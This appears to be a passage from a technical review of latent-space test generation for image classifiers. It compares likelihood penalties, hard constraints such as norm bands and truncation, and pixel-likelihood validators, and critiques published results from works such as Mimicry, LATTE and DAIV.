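With 16 coordinates, a draw from the prior scores about 9.2 (16/√3) on average, with a standard deviation of 1.35. A vector with one coordinate at 10 and the rest at 0 scores 15, better than practically every ordinary draw, even though it lies more than eight standard deviations outside the middle of the typical shell. For the MNIST generator, which had 32 coordinates, the average draw scores 18.5. A vector with 19 coordinates at 0 scores 19, above that average, even if the other 13 are arbitrarily far from 0.

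The penalty also flattens away from the origin. Moving a coordinate from 0 to 1 adds 0.63 to the penalty, from 1 to 2 adds 0.35, and from 2 to 3 adds 0.02. Moving it from 3 to any greater distance adds at most 0.00012. Returning a particle's coordinate from 10 to 5 therefore barely reduces the penalty, and even slightly higher classifier uncertainty at 10 is enough to outweigh that reduction. It is unknown whether Byun and colleagues' search ended at such vectors.

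### Penalties on the density and on the norm

The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum that does not have this defect. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the prior density is

Gaussian penalty = ½‖u‖² = ½(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²).

The penalty's slope at distance r from the origin is r, so the further out a latent vector is, the harder the penalty pulls it back toward the origin. But the penalty is lowest at the origin, where almost no samples from the prior fall.

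The norm-based penalty corrects for this by using the probability density of the norm, which takes volume into account. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of that density is

norm-based penalty = −(d − 1) ln r + ½r².

The penalty is lowest at r = √(d − 1), in the middle of the typical shell. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023) proposed using the distribution of the norm r to guide searches over the starting noise of diffusion models.

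The table compares the measures for three vectors with 16 coordinates each. Higher values are better for the plausibility term and worse for a penalty. The norm-based penalty is measured from its lowest value.

| Latent vector | Norm | Plausibility term | Gaussian penalty | Norm-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | 16 | 0 | infinite |
| Typical draw | 4 | 9.2 | 8 | 0.02 |
| One coordinate at 10, the rest at 0 | 10 | 15 | 50 | 28.3 |

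Only the norm-based penalty ranks the typical draw first. The Gaussian penalty correctly ranks the typical draw above the extreme vector, whose prior density is about 10¹⁸ times lower, but it ranks the origin above both.

This preference for the origin does more harm with some generators than with others. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, starts from 16,384 random numbers, so the typical norm is 128. When Samuel and colleagues varied the norm of the starting noise without changing its direction, the FID and an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on the resulting images both worsened on either side of 128. *StressDream* (2026) likewise reports that a video model can turn high-density noise from outside the shell into blurred people, or into people who change into vehicles. Leśniak and colleagues' GAN, by contrast, still produced recognisable faces from short vectors, though the faces were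 less varied. Even with such a GAN, a strong pull to the origin makes testing less useful, because it brings separate searches towards the same vector, whose image is probably an average one that the classifier gets right.

The norm-based penalty misses some atypical vectors. A vector with one coordinate at 4 and the other 15 at 0 has the same norm as a typical draw, so it receives the same penalty. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) warns that a correct norm does not prove a vector typical, but its formal definition of the typical set does not exclude this vector either. The definition compares the log-density per coordinate with its expected value, and for a standard normal distribution the log-density depends only on the norm. To exclude such a vector, a tester has to check a property other than the norm.

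Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) show in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* that for large d the norm-based penalty does little more than fix the average of the squared coordinates at 1. They also propose penalties on other powers. The average fourth power should be about 3 for a normal draw but is 16 for the vector with the spike, so this check would catch it. In one of their examples, the individual values followed the right distribution but formed a pattern, and the generated car was still unrealistic. They therefore add a penalty on the frequency spectrum, which reveals such patterns. Their latent vectors had 65,536 coordinates, and a vector with only 16 provides much less data for such a check.

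Rescaling the latent vector can also prevent the outward drift caused by random mutations. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020), each change first shrinks the latent vector by a factor of √(1 + ε²), where ε sets the size of the change, and then adds noise with variance ε²/(1 + ε²). The variances of the shrunken vector and the noise add up to 1, so a vector drawn from the prior still follows the prior after a random change. This no longer holds when the added vector is chosen by a search to mislead the classifier, so the method also limits that vector's log-likelihood, which amounts to limiting its squared length.

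### Choosing the weight

The penalty's weight determines how much the error or uncertainty must increase before the search accepts a less probable vector. To see the effect of each penalty in a simple model, suppose that the rest of the score improves by *a* for every unit that a vector moves outward along one axis, with all other coordinates at 0. The penalty has weight *w*, and the vector again has 16 coordinates, so 95% of draws from the prior have a norm between 2.63 and 5.37.

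With the Gaussian penalty, the search stops where the outward gain a equals the inward pull w·r, at r = a/w. This radius is within the 95% range only if w is between 0.19a and 0.38a. A smaller w lets the vector move out beyond the shell, and a larger w pulls it into the interior. In practice, a differs between images and directions, so no single weight will suit them all.

The norm-based penalty pulls the vector inward with strength w·(r − 15/r), where w is the penalty's weight and r is the vector's length. Any weight above 0.39a keeps the vector in the range, so a tester can set the weight higher than necessary. Doing so loses few failures because the penalty constrains only the vector's length, not its direction. For the same reason, a heavy weight does not prevent unrealistic images from vectors of the right length.

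The plausibility term behaves less predictably. Its pull on a coordinate is at most 0.86w, so if a is larger, nothing stops the coordinate from moving outward. If a is 0.5w, a coordinate can settle at 0.27, but one that starts beyond 1.28 moves away from the origin. About a fifth of the coordinates in an ordinary draw lie beyond 1.28 in either direction. A small change in the weight can therefore determine whether the search stays near the origin or moves away and does not return.

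Published weights can be small. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) adds the norm-based penalty to a search for starting noise that makes a text-to-image model produce pictures people would prefer. As in test generation, the search optimises the output of other networks, which can give high scores to bad images. *ReNO* uses a weight of 0.01 in all its experiments. At this weight, noise three standard deviations outside the shell incurs a penalty of only 0.045. One of the preference scores, which has a weight of 1, mostly ranges from −2 to 2. With 16,384 coordinates, a one-point gain on that score would offset the penalty for moving the norm from 128 to about 138, or 14 standard deviations.

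Eyring and colleagues also stop the search after at most 50 steps and cap the size of the gradient. In one demonstration, they searched for an image with as much of one colour as possible. The search recoloured the car in the picture and then began on the background, but did not produce a uniform block of colour. They attribute this to the well-trained generator and to noise that stayed in-distribution. The penalty may have contributed, but so may the small number of steps.

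Other work on image generators found the norm-based penalty too weak. *FMPlug* (2025) argues that the penalty changes too slowly around its minimum, where the norms of real draws are tightly concentrated, and replaces it with a hard constraint. By the calculation above, the penalty near its minimum is about (r − √(d − 1))² for any d, so a deviation of three standard deviations adds 4.5 before weighting. That is enough to hold the norm if the rest of the score can improve by much less than 4.5, but too little if it can improve by much more. *ORIGEN* (2025), which searches for noise that gives objects a requested orientation, also found the penalty ineffective. It suggests that the search was getting stuck at local optima, and notes that maximising a penalised score does not directly stop a vector from leaving the original distribution.

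There is little evidence on how strong the penalty should be for test generation. Byun and colleagues do not compare different weights. The closest comparison is by Merabishvili and colleagues, who varied truncation rather than a penalty. Truncation moves each latent vector a fixed proportion of the way towards the average vector. People accepted 11 of 25 MNIST tests without truncation, 20 when the vectors kept 60% of their distance from the average, and 17 when they kept 50%. The increase from 11 to 20 is substantial, but with 25 tests per setting, the drop from 20 to 17 could easily be chance.

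Several later test generators don't penalize unlikely latent vectors. The score in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) is just the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other. *DiffGAN* (2024) searches for images using two objectives, one that rewards disagreement between classifiers and one that rewards variety among the tests.

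Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, limit how far the search may move each coordinate instead of penalising distance. They tested traffic-sign classifiers with a conditional VAE of 16 coordinates. The failure rate was higher when they drew the starting vectors from a normal distribution than from a uniform one, and they explain that vectors far from the origin can decode to unrealistic images. If they are right, part of the increase comes from unrealistic images and is not evidence of faults in the classifier. A tester who finds more failures after reducing a penalty cannot tell from the failure count alone whether the extra failures have the same cause.

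### Holes in the prior

Even a well-chosen weight does not make the penalty target the gaps between the training encodings. The plausibility term, the Gaussian penalty and the norm-based penalty all depend only on the squares of the coordinates, so reversing the sign of any coordinate changes none of them. A vector with 16 non-zero coordinates has 65,536 versions that differ only in their signs, and each measure gives them all the same score, whether they lie among the training encodings or in a gap.

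A penalty can even guide the search into a hole. In the earlier one-coordinate example, the hole lay at 0, where all three measures are at their best. With many coordinates, the norm-based penalty keeps the search away from the origin but is the same everywhere on the shell. Adding more moments does not remove the problem, since Pasquini and colleagues penalised the first four moments and still obtained shoes from a generator of animals and vehicles. Holes should matter less in Byun and colleagues' system, because the second stage of their VAE brings the encodings closer to the prior.

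A penalty needs information about the training encodings or the decoder to respond to holes. One option is to replace the prior density with a density fitted to the encodings. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal, 2021) uses the decoder instead. It runs the decoder many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs differ. A tester can subtract a multiple of this difference from the score, or reject vectors for which it is too large.

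Notin and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on images of handwritten threes and searched for the thickest possible three. An unrestrained search eventually turned the digit into a white blob. When they rejected latent vectors with high decoder uncertainty, the digits grew thicker but remained threes.

Notin and colleagues report figures for a rule based on prior density only for data other than images. In a search for arithmetic formulas, 77% of the results were valid without any rule, 76% when the program rejected vectors improbable under the prior, and 98% when it rejected vectors with high decoder uncertainty. In a search for molecules by gradient ascent, only 4% were valid without a rule. The prior-based rule raised this to 57% and the uncertainty rule to 22%, although the search with the uncertainty rule found molecules with better values of the desired property. A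 prior-based rule can therefore greatly increase validity in one latent space without increasing it in another. The formula results are consistent with most invalid formulas coming from vectors that are not unusual under the prior.

It is less clear whether decoder uncertainty would reveal holes in an image model. For the threes, the uncertainty values for draws from the prior overlapped strongly with those for training encodings. The vectors that stood out came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. They had only two coordinates, and a penalty on the norm would have caught nearly all of them too.

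## What do hard limits on the latent search achieve?

Unlike a likelihood penalty, a plausibility constraint forbids some latent vectors no matter how much they would add to the score. The program can reject any step that leaves the allowed region, move the vector back to the region's edge, or use a method that generates only allowed vectors. The tester has to choose the shape and size of the region instead of a penalty weight. The search can still use the whole region, including parts where the decoder works badly.

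| Allowed region | What it excludes | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ball round the origin | Long vectors | The empty interior, gaps between the training encodings |
| Box round the origin | Any single extreme coordinate | Long vectors with many fairly large coordinates, gaps |
| Band round the typical shell | Vectors that are too short or too long | Gaps, and foreign images at an ordinary norm |
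| Ball round the encoding of a real image | Vectors far from a known image | Gaps near that image, changes of class if the ball is large |
| Mixtures of two known vectors | Anything beyond the two ends | Unclear images in between |
| Entries of a discrete codebook | Values the decoder never received in training | Strange combinations of familiar entries |

### Boxes and balls round the origin

The size of the region matters a great deal in verification. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region, and may return a counterexample if the proof fails. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) place a decoder in front of the network under test, so the verifier works on latent vectors instead of pixels. They tested this on a clothing classifier and a network that steers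 a drone, with seven tools and 93 generative models. The counterexamples resembled the training data much more closely than those found without a decoder.

These tools need a bounded region. Toledo and colleagues start from a ball of radius c around the origin and state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is correct for a single coordinate, but as coordinates are added, samples typically lie farther from the origin, and the ball soon excludes most of them. The verifiers also cannot represent a curved surface, so Toledo and colleagues replace the ball with the smallest box that encloses it, in which every coordinate lies between −c and c. The values below, calculated from the normal distribution, show that the two regions can cover very different shares of it.

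| Coordinates d | Typical norm √d | Prior draws inside the ball, c = 5 | Prior draws inside the box, c = 5 | Typical norm of points spread evenly over the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 93% | 99.999% | 11.5 |
| 32 | 5.7 | 19% | 99.998% | 16.3 |
| 512 | 22.6 | practically none | 99.97% | 65.3 |

The box therefore restores the coverage that the ball loses, but nearly all of its volume lies far outside the shell. The extra volume doesn't weaken a proof, which simply covers more than it needs to, but it does weaken a counterexample, because the verifier may have found it where the prior almost never puts a vector. Toledo and colleagues state the general rule that proving a property requires a region containing all the real inputs, while searching for failures requires a region containing only real inputs. Latent-space test generation searches for failures, so a box that suits a verifier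 is too large for it.

Shrinking the box helps only a little. With 16 coordinates, limits of ±2.95 still admit 95% of draws from the prior, but they also admit a vector with every coordinate at 2.95, whose norm is 11.8. *VeriFlow* (2024), which uses an invertible generative model called a flow, suggests either a prior whose density depends only on the largest absolute coordinate value, so that the most probable region is itself a box, or a verification method that accepts other shapes.

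### A band round the typical shell

A test generator that only decodes vectors and compares scores does not share the verifiers' difficulty with curved surfaces. It can check the norm directly and keep the search on the shell. Shubham, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space*, did this for a different task, making a generated face look older or younger without changing who it shows. Their generator is ProgressiveGAN, which turns 512 coordinates into a face of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A second network learns by trial and error which way to move the latent vector s, and a move is legal only if

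½ · |d − ‖s‖²| ≤ ε,

with d = 512 and ε = 3. A move outside this band ends the attempt and costs 25 points, when reaching a new age group earns 2 or 4.

The band is very narrow, allowing squared norms from 506 to 518 (norms from 22.49 to 22.76). The squared norm of a prior draw has a standard deviation of 32, so only about 15% of ordinary draws would pass the check. With an ε of about 31, 95% would pass. Realism can hardly require the narrower setting, since most of the draws the generator trained on lie outside it.

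On 300 new faces, the resulting paths preserved identity better than straight lines in the direction of greater age. A face-recognition network rated the aged faces 0.95 similar to the originals, compared with 0.90 for the best straight-line method, and four raters also preferred the faces from the new paths. Shubham and colleagues suggest that the band explains the high image quality. But their method also rewarded identity directly and allowed curved paths, and they did not test it without the band. In addition, their image-quality scores measure likeness to the starting face, so a method that changed the face little would score well.

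Like the norm-based penalty, the band ignores direction, so Pasquini and colleagues' shoes could pass with a slightly wider ε.

### Staying near a real image

Restricting the search to a ball around a real image's encoding limits the latent vector's direction as well as its length. It also gives more reason to trust the test's expected label, since the search starts from an image known to be a five and can't move far from its encoding.

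In a latent space with 16 coordinates, 95% of prior draws have norms between 2.63 and 5.37. A search that starts from a vector of norm 4 and moves at most 1.37 in any direction stays within that range. Two independent draws lie about 5.7 apart, so the search can cover roughly a quarter of the distance to another typical vector. With 512 coordinates, a radius of about 1.4 gives the same guarantee, but two draws lie 32 apart, so the search can cover only 4% of the distance. A tester who wants more variety can use a larger radius and check the norm separately. These calculations do not account for gaps, which may begin much closer to the encoding.

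Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, choose the radius from data. They collect pairs that consist of an image and a changed version of it, such as the same room under different lighting. A conditional VAE learns to produce the changed version from the original image and a latent vector, so the vector only describes the change. The allowed set for an image x is

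S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where g is the decoder. (A further network shifts and stretches the ball for each image, and ε applies before that adjustment.)

They then define two properties that such a set should have. The "necessary subset" property requires some image in the set to lie close to the real changed version. "Sufficient likelihood" requires the real changed version to be probable when the program draws vectors at random from the ball. Their first theorem links the radius to the quality of training. If r is the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, a radius of

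ε = B·r + √(K₁ + … + K_k)

is enough to reach a close approximation of the changed image. The K values limit how far the encoder's clouds depart from the prior in each of the k coordinates, and B is a constant that depends on them. As training approaches its theoretical optimum, the K values go to 0 and ε goes to r. With 16 coordinates and α = 5%, r is 5.13. The theorem therefore recommends a ball that reaches past the typical shell, because a smaller one would miss most of the changes that the VAE has learned.

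For CIFAR-10 photographs with common defects such as blur, the closest image in the ball differed from the real changed version by 0.005, and an average image by 0.029. For the lighting data, the values were 0.006 and 0.049. The set therefore contains good copies of real changes along with many images that do not copy the particular change being compared, as a varied set should.

Both properties concern whether the set contains the real changes. A test generator also needs everything in the set to be a real change, which neither property guarantees, because it searches for the most damaging image in the set. A ball that is somewhat too large would still have the necessary subset property, but the search might end at its faulty edge. The method also needs paired images, and it can only reveal failures under the kinds of change that the pairs show.

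### Mixing two known vectors

The constraint in Mimicry, the tool that Merabishvili and colleagues build on, comes from how it makes its vectors. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) use StyleGAN's intermediate vector w instead of the original z because earlier work found that changes to z can have erratic effects. They treat w as a stack of layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

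The program draws a vector w₀ for a chosen class and decodes it. If the classifier gets the image wrong, the program draws again. Otherwise it notes the classifier's second most probable class and draws a vector w_g for that class. Every image it then tries comes from

w′ = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w_g,

with a separate weight κ between 0 and 1 for each layer. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best sets of weights, looks for an image on which the classifier cannot decide between the two classes. Its main score is the difference between their probabilities divided by their sum. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, and two equal probabilities give 0. Another score rewards weights that differ from earlier ones. With both in use, the weights tended towards 0 or 1, so the search often took whole layers from one vector or the other instead of blending them.

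The search can never go beyond its two starting vectors in any layer, but this limit doesn't determine what people see in the images generated between them. Weißl and colleagues showed ten images per tool and collection to about 20 paid participants, who ticked every class they recognised, or none. The fourth column below is the first column minus source and target. It is approximate because people could tick several classes.

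| Images | Some class recognised | Source class | Target class | Only some other class | SINVAD, some class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 46.0% | 42.2% | 8% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4% | 41.7% | 28.0% | 25% | 75.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 86.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% | 30% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 47.0% | 8.9% | 24% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71.1% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 46% | 70.7% |

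Mimicry's images are usually recognisable, and on four of the five datasets they are clearly more recognisable than those from Kang and colleagues' SINVAD. The constraint explains only part of this difference, because Mimicry generates images with StyleGAN, which produces sharper pictures than the VAEs SINVAD uses. Ten images per tool is also a small sample, regardless of how many people assess them.

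Label preservation is much worse. In every collection, people chose the source class in fewer than half of their judgements, so a tester who kept it as the expected label would often count a correct classification as an error. This is partly because the search aims for images between two classes, and people should disagree about an image halfway between a five and a six. But on ImageNet, people chose a class that was neither source nor target in nearly half of their judgements. Mixing a hen with a shark may well produce an image that people take for a third animal, and limiting the search to the space between two good vectors does not prevent this.

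### Anchors and a codebook

LATTE also moves the latent vector towards other classes, but stops early and then repairs it. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang use a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE). During training, it learns a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors, and the decoder only receives entries from that list. The model has no standard normal prior, so the typical shell and its empty interior do not apply to LATTE.

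To make a test, the program encodes a correctly classified image, the seed, and an image from another class, the anchor. It divides the straight line between them into ten equal steps and takes E of them:

z′ = z_seed + (E/10)·(z_anchor − z_seed).

It then replaces z′ with the nearest codebook entries and decodes the result. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one image, and the classifier's output does not guide the next attempt, so this is not a search in the usual sense. Variety comes from pairing each seed with many anchors. With E above 5, the images came to resemble the anchor, and Duan and colleagues settled on E = 3.

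The comparison of LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry used 100 seeds per classifier. The failure counts are apparently out of 10,000 tests, but the description doesn't make clear whether that is the total or the number per seed. Drift is the average distance, for each collection, between the seed and the test image in the features of DINOv2, a pretrained image network.

| Classifier | Failures, LATTE | Failures, Mimicry | Failures, SINVAD | Drift, LATTE | Drift, Mimicry | Drift, SINVAD |
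|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 2,982 | 2,451 | 322 | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 5,513 | 4,287 | 684 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 6,284 | 5,429 | 815 | 0.066 | 0.114 | 0.093 |

LATTE was also the fastest, taking about 9 seconds for 10,000 MNIST tests compared with nearly 40 for Mimicry. As E increased, failures rose and then levelled off at E = 3 or 4, while drift kept growing and reached about 0.29 on MNIST at E = 5. The failure counts for LeNet-5 at E = 3 are inconsistent, with 2,875 in the main comparison and more than 4,300 in the experiment on E.

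A "failure" here means that the classifier's label for the test differs from its label for the seed, and Duan and colleagues say that such a change is not a definite error. No person checked the images. A test that has moved 30% of the way from a four to a nine may or may not still be a four, and a low drift score cannot settle it because a small stroke can turn one digit into another. Their experiment on E also starts at 1, so it does not show how many labels would change if the program only encoded and decoded the seed. This matters for detailed photographs that a VQ-VAE reproduces imperfectly.

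Comparing two classifiers gives a stricter criterion, because if they disagree on a valid image, at least one is wrong. On house numbers, two classifiers disagreed on LATTE's images in 4,991 of 10,000 cases. Their accuracies are 96.17% and 95.57%, so on ordinary test images they can disagree at most 8.3% of the time, the sum of their error rates. LATTE's images are evidently far from ordinary for these classifiers. They could be hard but readable house numbers, which would make LATTE very useful, or unreadable, and the count is compatible with both.

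The codebook guarantees that the decoder receives only familiar entries, but it does not limit how those entries combine into an image. This is a weaker guarantee than Duan and colleagues claim when they argue that the codebook keeps every test on or near the set of plausible images. Their codebook has 512 entries. If an image used a 7 by 7 grid of them, there would be about 10¹³³ possible grids, and surely almost none would show anything recognizable. Keeping each test a short step from a real image probably does more to keep it plausible than the codebook does.

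### Truncation

Truncation needs no second image. The program computes the average w̄ of many intermediate vectors and moves each new vector w towards it:

w′ = w̄ + ψ·(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the average is w̄ = (0.5, 1.0), and w = (2.5, −1.0). The difference w − w̄ is (2.0, −2.0). With ψ = 0.6, the program keeps 60% of that difference, which gives w′ = (1.7, −0.2) and reduces the distance from the average from 2.83 to 1.70. With ψ = 1, w doesn't change, and as ψ approaches 0, every vector moves toward the average.

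Truncation moves every latent vector toward the average by the same proportion, whereas a ball would leave most vectors unchanged and stop the extreme ones at its edge. The most extreme vector therefore remains the most extreme after truncation, though it is closer to the average. Truncation also reduces variety, because it shrinks the distance between any two vectors by the same factor. It is used in the hope that the decoder was trained on more examples near the average and works better there.

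Merabishvili and colleagues measured how this affects tests. They used Mimicry's StyleGAN2 generators to test small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The program decodes a random starting vector, or seed, without truncation. It keeps the seed only if the classifier returns the intended class with enough confidence and a clear lead over the runner-up. It then truncates the vector, mixes in layers from a rival class, and repeatedly halves the range of mixing weights to find the smallest weight that changes the classifier's label. The changed image must remain similar to the truncated original, and the two images form a boundary pair.

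Each setting had 25 pairs. Two assessors, who knew the source class but not the truncation level, decided whether each changed image was a valid example of that class and settled disagreements by discussion. This tests label preservation as well as validity, since a clear image of the rival class would fail. Diversity in the table is the average LPIPS distance between accepted images. LPIPS compares features from a trained network, and the average is higher for a more varied set.

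| Setting | MNIST: accepted | MNIST: diversity | Fashion-MNIST: accepted | Fashion-MNIST: diversity | CIFAR-10: accepted | CIFAR-10: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 (44%) | 0.194 | 23 (92%) | 0.240 | 13 (52%) | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 (48%) | 0.224 | 24 (96%) | 0.236 | 13 (52%) | 0.404 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 (64%) | 0.215 | 25 (100%) | 0.173 | 16 (64%) | 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 (56%) | 0.190 | 25 (100%) | 0.203 | 15 (60%) | 0.406 |
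| ψ = 0.6 | 20 (80%) | 0.152 | 24 (96%) | 0.166 | 17 (68%) | 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 (68%) | 0.143 | 25 (100%) | 0.170 | 16 (64%) | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 15 (60%) | 0.252 | 22 (88%) | 0.214 | 13 (52%) | 0.421 |

On MNIST, truncation to 0.6 nearly doubled acceptance and reduced diversity by about a fifth. On CIFAR-10, it raised acceptance from 52% to 68% and reduced diversity by a tenth. On Fashion-MNIST, acceptance had almost no room to improve, so truncation mainly reduced diversity, by about 30%.

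The data support a moderate benefit from truncation on MNIST, but no particular best value of ψ. If truncation made no difference there, a gap as wide as 11 to 20 would still occur in about 2% of such experiments, or about 9% after allowing for the choice of the best among five truncation levels. The general rise across the six fixed settings is better evidence, because chance alone would produce a trend that strong about 1% of the time. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weak, since chance would produce a gap as wide as 13 to 17 nearly 40% of the time. These calculations treat the settings as independent, although they share seeds.

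The adaptive schedule lowers ψ in steps from 1 to 0.5 and stops once the seed gives a usable candidate, so a good seed is truncated no more than necessary. Merabishvili and colleagues recommend it, mainly because it rescues seeds the filter would otherwise discard. On MNIST, 12 of the 15 accepted tests came from rescued seeds, and the program needed 161 seeds for its 25 pairs, compared with 455 at ψ = 0.6. The accepted tests were also more varied than at any other setting. But people accepted fewer tests than at ψ = 0.6, and on Fashion-MNIST acceptance was the lowest of any setting. On CIFAR-10, acceptance was the same with the schedule as without truncation, and the schedule used 255 seeds, more than twice as many as ψ = 0.5. (The seed counts in the article's text do not all match its table.) The schedule suits testers who are short of seeds better than those who are short of people's time.

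Merabishvili and colleagues also used truncation as the search itself. Their "first-flip" method lowers ψ until the classifier's label changes, without mixing in a rival class. People accepted 19 of 25 results on MNIST, all 25 on Fashion-MNIST and 16 of 25 on CIFAR-10. A classifier can thus fail on recognisable garments that lie closer to the average than the ones it got right, so a search near the centre of the latent space can still find failures.

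The seed filter complicates all of these results because it depends on the system under test. It discards every seed whose image the classifier gets wrong before the search starts, although some of these images may be readable and would count as genuine failures. It can also keep unreadable images that the classifier labels with confidence. A different classifier would let through different seeds, so the acceptance rates are not a sound basis for comparing two classifiers.

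Merabishvili and colleagues define the "fault rate" as the proportion of validated images that the classifier gets wrong, but the numbers they publish are accepted tests divided by seeds. Under their definition the rate would always be 100%, because every boundary pair contains a changed label by construction. For MNIST at ψ = 0.6, the published rate is 20 out of 455, or 4.4%. It measures how many accepted tests each seed yields on average, so it can rise without any change in the classifier or in the quality of the tests. On CIFAR-10 it almost tripled, from 4.7% without truncation to 13.5% at ψ = 0.5, mostly because the number of seeds fell from 275 to 118. The number of accepted tests only rose from 13 to 16.

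## Can the likelihood of the decoded image be used instead?

The latent vectors of Pasquini and colleagues' shoe images stay within limits on the norm and the moments, so only the pixels show that the images are unlike the training images. A tester can therefore decode the vector and compute the image's likelihood, which is the density that a model of the training images assigns to it. An invertible flow gives an exact value and a VAE gives an approximate one, but a tester who generates images with a GAN has to train a second model to check them.

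### Reconstruction probability

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) checks images with a VAE whose decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. The program encodes the image, draws one latent vector from the resulting distribution and decodes it. It then computes the reconstruction probability, which is the probability of the original image under the decoder's pixel distribution. If that distribution is normal, each pixel lowers the logarithm of this probability by half the square of its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. One pixel that is eight standard deviations off therefore lowers the logarithm as much as 64 pixels that are each one standard deviation off.

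An image passes if its reconstruction probability is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues treat every image in a second dataset, which has the same image size but different classes, as invalid. They use Fashion-MNIST for digits and CIFAR-10 for house numbers. They choose the threshold with the highest F-measure, which balances wrongly rejected against wrongly accepted images and is 1 when there are no errors. The highest F-measure was 0.99 for digits and 0.94 for house numbers. Later papers call this validator DAIV.

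They applied it to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines running the classifier with symbolic analysis to find inputs that activate more of the classifier's neurons. All three tools work on pixels, not latent vectors. The VAE rejected 42% of the tests on average, but all of DeepConcolic's. For the four MNIST classifiers, it rejected over 90% of the tests DeepXplore made by covering part of the digit with a patch, but under 1% of those made by blacking out small areas.

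These percentages depend heavily on which model checks the tests. Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, which computes the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it. Its F-measure for digits was also 0.99. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of the DLFuzz tests for three of the MNIST classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of the tests for all four. Both models separate digits from clothes almost perfectly, but a generated test is usually an altered digit, and no altered digits were used to choose the threshold. The models' agreement on clothing is therefore weak evidence of how accurate either one is on tests.

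### Invalid tests and neuron coverage

Many test generators try to raise neuron coverage, the share of a classifier's neurons whose output exceeds a set value on at least one test. The idea comes from software testing, where a test suite that runs more of the program's code is usually considered more thorough. An invalid input to ordinary software normally triggers separate error-handling code, but a classifier has no separate part for invalid images, so they activate the same neurons as valid ones.

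Dola and colleagues give an example with LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons. The first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 of them (0.692), and adding the first 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 (0.808). A tester who looked only at coverage would think the suite had improved, although the six additional neurons responded only to images that the VAE had rejected.

Across eight classifiers, three tools and four measures of coverage, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of cases. This figure overstates the effect, because a third of the cases involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. Without DeepConcolic, the share calculated from the published tables is somewhat more than half. Plain neuron coverage also hardly differed between valid and invalid tests for the house-number classifiers. The evidence still shows that a test suite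 with higher coverage is not necessarily better, and the same caution applies to any latent search that rewards coverage.

### Adding the likelihood to the search

Dola and colleagues also use the reconstruction probability to guide the search. They maximise

obj = obj1 + λ·obj2,

where obj1 is the score of an existing test generator, obj2 is the reconstruction probability and λ is a weight. With DeepXplore as the existing tool, obj1 rewards newly activated neurons and disagreement between several classifiers. At each step, the program computes how obj changes with every pixel, applies DeepXplore's limits on the allowed changes, and moves the image a small distance in the direction that raises obj. This is gradient ascent on the image itself. The program saves the image and moves on to the next one if the classifier is wrong and the reconstruction probability is above the threshold. It gives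 up after 30 steps.

Starting from 200 images per classifier, the new search found 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. (The counts for the individual MNIST classifiers give a ratio of 5.3.) Most of the gain on MNIST came from three classifiers, for which the total rose from 7 valid tests with DeepXplore alone to 139 with the new search. For the fourth, the number rose from 29 to 52. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

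"Valid" here means accepted by the VAE that guided the search, as Dola and colleagues acknowledge. This weakens the result, because a search that maximises a VAE's output will find images that the VAE scores highly, including any that it scores highly by mistake. No person looked at the tests. In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) also added a distribution term to existing test generators and report only 2% to 10% more valid inputs.

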